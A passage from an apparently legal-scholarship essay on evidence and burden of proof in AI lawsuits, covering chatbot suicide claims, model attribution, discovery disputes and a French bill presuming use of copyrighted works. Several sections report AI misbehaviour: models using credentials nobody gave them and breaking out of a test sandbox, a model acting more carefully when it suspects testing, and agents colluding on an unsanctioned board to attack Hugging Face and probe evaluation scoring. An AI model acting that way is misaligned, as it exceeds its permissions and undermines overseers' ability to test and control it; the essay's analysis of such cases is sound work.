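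None of these families needs a rate to show what the chatbot wrote, because they have the conversations. Group statistics are better suited to showing general causation, meaning whether a chatbot's messages can contribute to a suicide at all, but good ones would be hard to get. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If researchers offered a chatbot to a million people for a year and withheld it from another million, they could expect about 140 suicides in the second group. If the chatbot raised the risk by a tenth, the difference would be 14 deaths, too few to tell from chance. No ethics board would approve a trial of a version that researchers suspected was dangerous. Researchers could study less drastic outcomes, such as whether users contact a helpline, but would then have to show how those relate to deaths.

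Specific causation is harder to prove. Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendant's conduct need not be the only cause of a harm, but it is not a cause if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI has answered the Raine suit by saying that Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. The same kind of argument defeated Peterson in the Vioxx case. It is an argument about the individual, and a family can answer it with evidence about that person.

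Some conversations are much stronger evidence than others. If a user returned to the same dark subject every night for months, that is about as likely whether or not the chatbot affected the outcome, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If he wrote that he was going to tell his parents, the chatbot discouraged him, and he dropped the idea, the exchange is much more probable if the chatbot made a difference. A court can weigh such an exchange without a relative risk. A measured rate then adds little, though it may help show whether the developer was careless.

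Ramakrishnan proposes that a claim should reach the jury without further evidence of a breach of duty if the model behaved much as a person does when committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed legitimate expectations of safety. A developer could not then defend itself by showing that its model gives such a reply only once in a million. But the proposal covers only the breach, so a family would still have to show that the reply made a difference.

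### Which model did it?

Sometimes the harm and its cause are clear, but not which model was responsible. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported tests of Anthropic's new model, Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In this sandbox, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

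Suppose a company runs Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 equally often on similar work and finds that one of them used a password nobody gave it, but has no record of which one. The test rates predict about 3.1 such incidents from Mythos 5.2 for every 39 from Mythos 5, so the probability that Mythos 5 was responsible is 39 / (39 + 3.1), or about 93%.

This is a blue bus case. The 93% depends only on how the two models behave in general, and the test results would be the same whichever model had used the password. The evidence therefore fails the sensitivity test of Enoch and colleagues. It also fails Smith's test, since nobody would need a special explanation if the newer model turned out to have used the password. If both models belong to one developer, a claimant may not need to show which one used it. The problem matters when the models come from different developers, or when a claim concerns a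 defect that only one of them has.

A strict probabilist would accept the 93% if the inputs were sound, but they may not be. Models are seldom used equally, because customers move to newer ones. Rates measured in tests may also differ from rates in ordinary use. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, its rate in ordinary work could be well above 3.1%. The last column shows the result if Mythos 5.2's rate were 20%, a hypothetical figure, and Mythos 5's stayed at 39%.

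| Mythos 5's share of use | Probability it was Mythos 5, at test rates | Probability if Mythos 5.2's real rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 66% |
| 20% | 76% | 33% |
| 10% | 58% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% |

The company can find its usage in its bills. The rates are a bigger problem because Anthropic chose the scenarios used to measure them. Scott makes the same point about business software, where a vendor's test on past data may not resemble the customer's live website. If courts divided damages by share of risk, as some did in the DES cases, they would also need the rates in actual use.

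An expert could improve on the general rates by recreating the incident. She could give both models the same task, files and instructions 200 times each and count how often each one looks for the password. The result would still be a statistic, but it would be about these circumstances rather than Anthropic's scenarios, much as the tyre tracks in Wells's experiment came from the accident itself. She would need access to both models, and a model that detects the replay could behave differently than it would in real use.

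### When investigators can read the records

Good records remove most of this difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

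An investigator who somehow knew those two totals but lacked the agents' records could say only that any agent on the board was 58% likely to have joined. That is above the civil threshold for all 1,200, so the 500 or so that did not take part would be in the position of the paying spectators in Cohen's gatecrasher case. METR could tell the two groups apart because it could read what the agents had done and written. From the same records, it concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. That conclusion is less secure than the count, because an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what determined its actions.

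Nobody in that case has to infer whose agents they were. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A measured rate is much better evidence of foreseeability than of attribution. If a developer connected a model to the internet after its own tests had shown the model leaving its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, that percentage would be direct evidence of what the developer knew at the time.

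## Who should bear the burden when the developer holds the records?

Unlike METR, most people with a claim against an AI developer can't read its records. If a novelist claims that a developer used her obscure novel, her only strong evidence is probably in the developer's files, but she usually has to convince a court that her claim has some substance before she can see them. The court can help her by ordering the developer to open its files, by holding missing files against it, or by presuming that it used her novel unless it proves otherwise.

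### The privatisation of proof

Cen and colleagues use the term "privatization of proof" for cases where one side controls the evidence and can demand reasons for any request to see it, while the facts that would supply those reasons are in the same closed files. Their clearest examples come from criminal trials involving TrueAllele, a commercial program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015 a California appeal court refused to let the defence examine the program's source code, partly because published articles already described its method. In 2021 a New Jersey court allowed it in a case where the defence could point to a similar program, whose code another court had ordered to be disclosed. An audit of that code had found a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt and that nobody could have spotted from the documentation. Courts did not order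 disclosure in 21 of the 24 cases where TrueAllele's code was in dispute.

Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI developers have and their opponents usually lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs of how people use the model, expertise, computing power, and software tools for running large tests. Access to the data may achieve little without the means to search it. In the New York Times's suit, OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. The publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching when one machine lost their programs and results, and each side blamed the other for the loss. The publishers then sent OpenAI nearly 500 million requests to admit facts, and OpenAI called answering them an unreasonable burden. The court appears to have settled on a method in which the publishers supply web addresses and six-word sequences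 from their articles, and OpenAI runs the search.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test to settle such disputes earlier. The judge first decides whether the claimant could prove her claim with everything the developer has but not with what she already has. She may continue only if both conditions hold. The judge then works out the least access that would let her reproduce the elements of her claim. Finally, the judge compares the ratio of benefit to risk for that access with the ratio for the access she wants. The benefit is what equivalent access would cost her by other means, and the risk is the developer's possible loss, weighted by its likelihood.

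Suppose the minimum is permission to question the model many times, which has a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $10,000, a ratio of 20. A tool for searching the training data has a benefit of $5 million and a risk of $100,000, a ratio of 50, so the judge should allow it. A full copy of the data has a benefit of $6 million but a risk of $2 million, a ratio of 3, so the judge should refuse it. Finally, the developer may offer a substitute that is as useful to the claimant and has at least as high a ratio.

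The test's figures are its weak point because a developer will estimate its own risk and has an incentive to overestimate it. The first step also requires the judge to guess what the files could prove before anyone outside the company has read them. Still, the test sensibly guarantees anyone with a legally recognised claim the minimum access needed to make it.

### When the files are gone

In the third step, a developer unwilling to open its files can instead accept an adverse inference, a conclusion that evidence would have hurt the side that withheld or lost it. Courts more often consider this inference when someone has destroyed records. The news publishers allege such destruction in their July 2026 motion about the chats missing from OpenAI's sample.

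In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. If that party was merely careless, the judge may do no more than is necessary to cure the harm. Before 2015, some courts, including the federal appeal court that covers New York, allowed the presumption for negligence too. Judges have other powers when a party disobeys a court order to keep or produce evidence.

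Bayes' rule partly supports the caution. Suppose the other evidence makes it 30% likely that a developer used a novel, and that developers who used it are three times as likely to have deleted their file lists as developers who did not. The missing list then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability to 56%. But if the company deletes every such list after 90 days regardless of its contents, the ratio is 1 and the deletion is not evidence either way. Proof of intent rules out this innocent explanation, but the evidence of intent is usually in the developer's own emails, so the claimant again depends on records the developer holds.

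Adverse inference also has a gap that favors developers. The duty to preserve records generally begins when a party should expect a lawsuit, and a developer that never made a list of the books it used has not destroyed one.

### The French bill

The *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a bill by French senators from several parties, would require courts in civil cases to presume that the provider of an AI model or system used a protected work if one indication makes that use plausible. The indication could come from the system's development, deployment or output. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it did not use the work. The Senate adopted the bill unanimously on 8 April.

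The Senate had first sought the opinion of the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, which also advises parliament on bills. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), dated 19 March, found no constitutional obstacle and no conflict with EU law. It reasoned that only the provider has the facts, and that the bill makes the two sides more equal at trial. It also confirmed that a single indication can be enough. Examples include the system's answers, technical expert reports, scientific articles, the provider's own public statements and facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits. US courts can force far more disclosure than French ones, so an author in France could rely on facts that came out in a US case.

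The Conseil d'Etat stressed that the bill creates a presumption of use, not of infringement. EU law allows developers to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. A developer could therefore admit using a novel and argue that it was entitled to. That defence would be much weaker if the indication of use was that the developer had downloaded a pirate library, because this would also suggest that its access was unlawful.

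### How strong must the indication be?

The indications that lawmakers have in mind vary widely in strength. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026), the committee report on the bill in the National Assembly, the lower house, lists proof that a developer used pirate libraries, long passages that researchers have extracted from models, and output "in the style of" an artist. Its example of the last is the images imitating the Japanese studio Ghibli that spread in March 2025.

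A long extracted passage can have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or more. The pirate library gives only a base rate, which may be high or low depending on how much of the library the developer kept. Resemblance in style is the weakest evidence of the three. Jean Bodart, whose centrist group supported the bill, told the committee that a model can pick up a style indirectly, without absorbing the artist's works. He is right that resemblance should not be enough on its own, at least for a famous artist with thousands of imitators. An ordinary membership test would presumably count as a technical expert report, but its result barely changes the probability.

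In *Amendement N°AC15*, Prisca Thevenot (2026), from President Macron's party, proposed raising the threshold from a single indication to a body of "concordant and serious" ones. She argued that the low threshold would encourage unfounded lawsuits, which could weigh heavily on French and European companies. Maurel answered that her amendment would make creators prove what the presumption was meant to let them establish. The committee rejected the amendment on 2 June.

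Maurel's argument is stronger. The French Civil Code already lets judges infer a fact from "serious, precise and concordant" presumptions, so an author who met Thevenot's threshold would hardly need a new law. But a wording between hers and the Senate's is possible, and a list of indications that are never enough alone, including style, would address much of her worry.

*Amendement N°AC6* (Bothorel, 2026), which was also rejected, would have applied the presumption only if an author established several things together. One was a similarity between her work and training data that the provider had declared or that someone could identify. Authors usually cannot see this data, so the condition could easily defeat the presumption's purpose. The amendment's better idea was to ask whether the provider had documents showing that it had left the work out.

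### Can a developer prove a negative?

The most common objection to the bill is that no developer could rebut the presumption. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in a French business publication, argues that the law would impose the impossible task of proving a negative, multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI. Maurel reports that the industry asks how anyone could identify one item among billions collected from the internet. He replies that developers are responsible for choosing their data and keeping track of it, as in other industries. Béatrice Piron, a deputy who broke with most of her group to support the bill, said that a provider would only have to keep a register of its training data.

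A developer can usually search its training data for a particular text. The KTH researchers searched OLMo 2's 4 trillion tokens of training data for copies of their documents. At roughly four bytes a token, that is about 16 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. If a search of the complete final training files finds no long passage from a novel, the developer has good evidence that it did not train on the original text. Such a search would miss paraphrased copies and many altered images or recordings.

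The objection is much stronger for a developer that no longer has its data. Some developers have had good reasons to delete it, including privacy law. In its 2025 settlement with book authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded. A developer can preserve most of the evidence without keeping the copies if, before deleting them, it records their titles and sources or a short digital fingerprint of each file.

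The burden can also fall on a company that never had the records. The Senate's text covers providers of systems as well as models, so it would reach a small firm that builds an app on a model it bought. The Conseil d'Etat notes that such a firm can bring the model's supplier into the lawsuit and pass on some or all of the liability. Maurel opposed limiting the bill to model providers because some system providers also customise and enrich the models they sell. It would be fairer to let the firm avoid the burden by naming its supplier, since only the supplier can search the records.

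### Out of time, twice

The bill has not become law. The Assembly ran out of time for it in June (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale*). The Socialist group put it on the agenda again for 19 November, and the committee adopted a compromise amendment on the 18th (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). Members of the far-right National Rally, who had opposed the bill in committee, then filed a series of further changes, which *PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026) describes as an attempt to slow the debate. The deputies never reached a vote (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*).

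The compromise may cause delay, because a changed text has to go back to the Senate. Maurel had refused all changes in June because only a text identical to the Senate's could pass before parliament stops work for the 2027 presidential election.

### Presumptions in EU law

The EU has written or considered several similar rules. They differ in what triggers the presumption, and some cover injuries rather than copying.

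| Rule | What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| French bill, Senate text | One indication makes use plausible | The provider used the work | Not adopted |
| European Parliament resolution, March 2026 | The provider has not been fully transparent | The provider used any protected work concerned | Not binding |
| Product Liability Directive, failure to disclose | The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
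| Product Liability Directive, excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | The defendant disobeys an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system | The defendant breached its duty of care | Withdrawn |

The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026, which Maurel quotes, goes further than the French bill in one respect. The French bill requires an author to show something that makes use plausible, whereas under the Parliament's proposal a developer's secrecy would be enough under certain conditions, even for a work it was very unlikely to have used. That gives developers a stronger reason to publish their sources, but it would also lead to more false findings against those that don't. Current EU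 rules require much less. A developer must publish a summary of its training content that lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken (less for small companies). An author with a modest website can't learn from that summary whether their work was used. Another rejected French amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would nevertheless have exempted providers that comply with EU transparency rules.

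The Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, including AI, and compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover copyright or discrimination. Under Article 9, if the man with the rash, who ended up in hospital and had deleted his chat, presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, a court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its own copy of the chat. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

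If the company fails to produce the chat, Article 10 of the directive requires the court to presume that the chatbot was defective. The claimant would still have to prove that the defect injured him, unless the injury is of a kind typically consistent with such a defect, in which case the court presumes causation too. The company can rebut both presumptions. It may also be able to argue that the directive doesn't cover the claim, because the preamble excludes information as such from the meaning of "product", and lawyers can argue over whether a chatbot's bad advice is a software defect or just bad information.

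The second route, for excessively difficult cases, still requires the claimant to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. That may change little in Ireland, where civil claimants need only prove their case on the balance of probabilities, but it should change more in Germany, where a civil judge has to be fully convinced.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who had to prove that a company was at fault, including those with claims outside the product rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant who suspects that a recruitment tool discriminated against him, or an author like the novelist, must therefore rely on other EU laws or on national rules of evidence.

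### Sanofi Pasteur and automatic presumptions

A case about a vaccine partly determines whether a country may write its own presumption. A Frenchman known as Mr W was vaccinated against hepatitis B in 1998 and 1999 and developed symptoms of multiple sclerosis soon after the last injection. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. As evidence of one, his family relied on the timing, the absence of the disease in his and his relatives' history, and the number of similar reports.

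In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a national court could find a defect and a causal link from circumstantial evidence if it was serious, specific and consistent. Requiring proof from medical research would have made many claims impossible. But the Court also barred rules that require judges to find causation whenever certain predetermined facts are present, because product liability law at the time put the burden of proof on the victim.

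The Conseil d'Etat quotes the first half of that approach, the principle that each country sets its own rules on how parties prove facts and how much proof they need. The second half could count against the French bill, which also makes a presumption follow from a fact. The bill probably survives because EU copyright law has no equivalent rule that puts the whole burden on the author, and because the French judge would decide in each case whether an indication makes use plausible. A law that required judges to presume use whenever a listed indication was present would be much closer to what the Court rejected.

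The timing of Mr W's illness was also weak evidence by the standards of the earlier sections. Multiple sclerosis often appears in young adults, many of whom had just been vaccinated, so some cases would follow an injection by chance. The Court left national judges to weigh the evidence and required them to consider the producer's evidence too.

### What the answer of a chatbot can show

Courts can also presume use without a statute. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher is suing over a chatbot's summary of one of its articles. A Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice how copyright law applies to the chatbot's training and answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its model on the publisher's articles, but he presumed that the chatbot had used them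 in its answers. The opinion does not bind the Court, which Maurel expects to rule in early 2027.

Likelihood ratios support that division. A chatbot is far more likely to summarise an article correctly if it has the text. But if it can fetch the page while answering, it will produce the same summary whether or not the page was in its training data, so the summary is hardly any evidence of training. Under the French bill, a judge would therefore have to ask which use an output makes plausible. Someone who wants to prove training should test the model with its search tools switched off, as GEMA's lawyers did in Munich.

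### A lower standard or a reason to produce evidence?

Opponents of the French bill see a presumption as a lower standard of proof, while supporters see it as a way to make the better-informed side disclose what it knows. Which view is right depends on how many innocent developers can clear themselves.

Suppose 100 authors each sue a different developer. Each author has a positive membership test that makes it 30% likely that the developer used her work, which is roughly what the KTH test gives when the prior is 10%. So 30 of the developers used the work and 70 did not. Under the ordinary civil standard all 100 authors lose, and the courts make 30 mistakes. Now suppose that a positive test triggers a presumption that the developer used the work. Suppose also that an innocent developer with a complete register always rebuts the presumption, and that a guilty developer never does.

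| Share of innocent developers with a register | Innocent developers cleared | Innocent developers held liable | Probability that a developer that fails to clear itself used the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 30% |
| 50% | 35 | 35 | 46% |
| 80% | 56 | 14 | 68% |
| 90% | 63 | 7 | 81% |

If no developers keep registers, the presumption only replaces a 50% standard with a 30% one. If 80% keep them, a developer's failure to clear itself has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability that it used the work to 68%. The break-even point is 57%. When more developers than that keep registers, a court that applies the presumption makes fewer than 30 mistakes per 100 cases and never holds anyone liable on a probability below 50%. A strict legal probabilist could accept that, even though the initial evidence was weak.

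The French bill's presumption should lead more developers to keep a register, since a register would save an innocent developer from paying. US wage law works in a similar way, as the Tyson case showed, but it also requires employers to keep records, whereas the French bill imposes no such duty on developers.

This argument fails for models that have already been trained. The Senate's text applies to lawsuits already under way when the law takes effect, and a developer cannot now write a register for a model it trained in 2022 on data it has since deleted. For existing models, the presumption can bring out records that still exist, but otherwise it only lowers the standard of proof. Thevenot asked for a six-month delay so that providers could adapt, but the committee left the text unchanged. A longer delay, or a rule limiting the presumption to models trained after the law takes effect, would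 fit the supporters' argument better, though it would leave out most of the works already used for training.

A register also has to be accurate and complete. Bodart warned that a provider with sole control of its data could give the judge a partial or cleaned-up version. If guilty developers can do that, a register that shows no wrongdoing is weaker evidence of innocence. A developer could deposit a fingerprint of the register with a notary on the day training begins, which would expose later changes but not an omission made at the start. A court-appointed expert could then compare the register with download logs and computing records. The Conseil d'Etat notes that judges can order such an examination while protecting trade secrets.

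When developers commonly keep honest registers, a developer's failure to produce one has some of the qualities that philosophers found missing in bare percentages. A developer that had not used the novel would probably have produced its register, so the failure is sensitive evidence in Enoch and colleagues' sense. If an innocent developer had a register and still lost by withholding it, that would need some special explanation, which is roughly what Smith asks for.

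The 90% crawl is harder. The developer's admission makes it plausible that it used the author's page, so under the French bill she would win unless the developer could show that its program had skipped the page. It can't, because it kept no list, and its failure to show this doesn't change the 90% probability. A court that required more than a percentage would still have reason to find for her if, before the program ran, the law had set out the consequences of keeping no list. The developer would then be liable partly for its own failure to keep a record that only it could have made. Without such a law, the court would be relying on the 90% alone.
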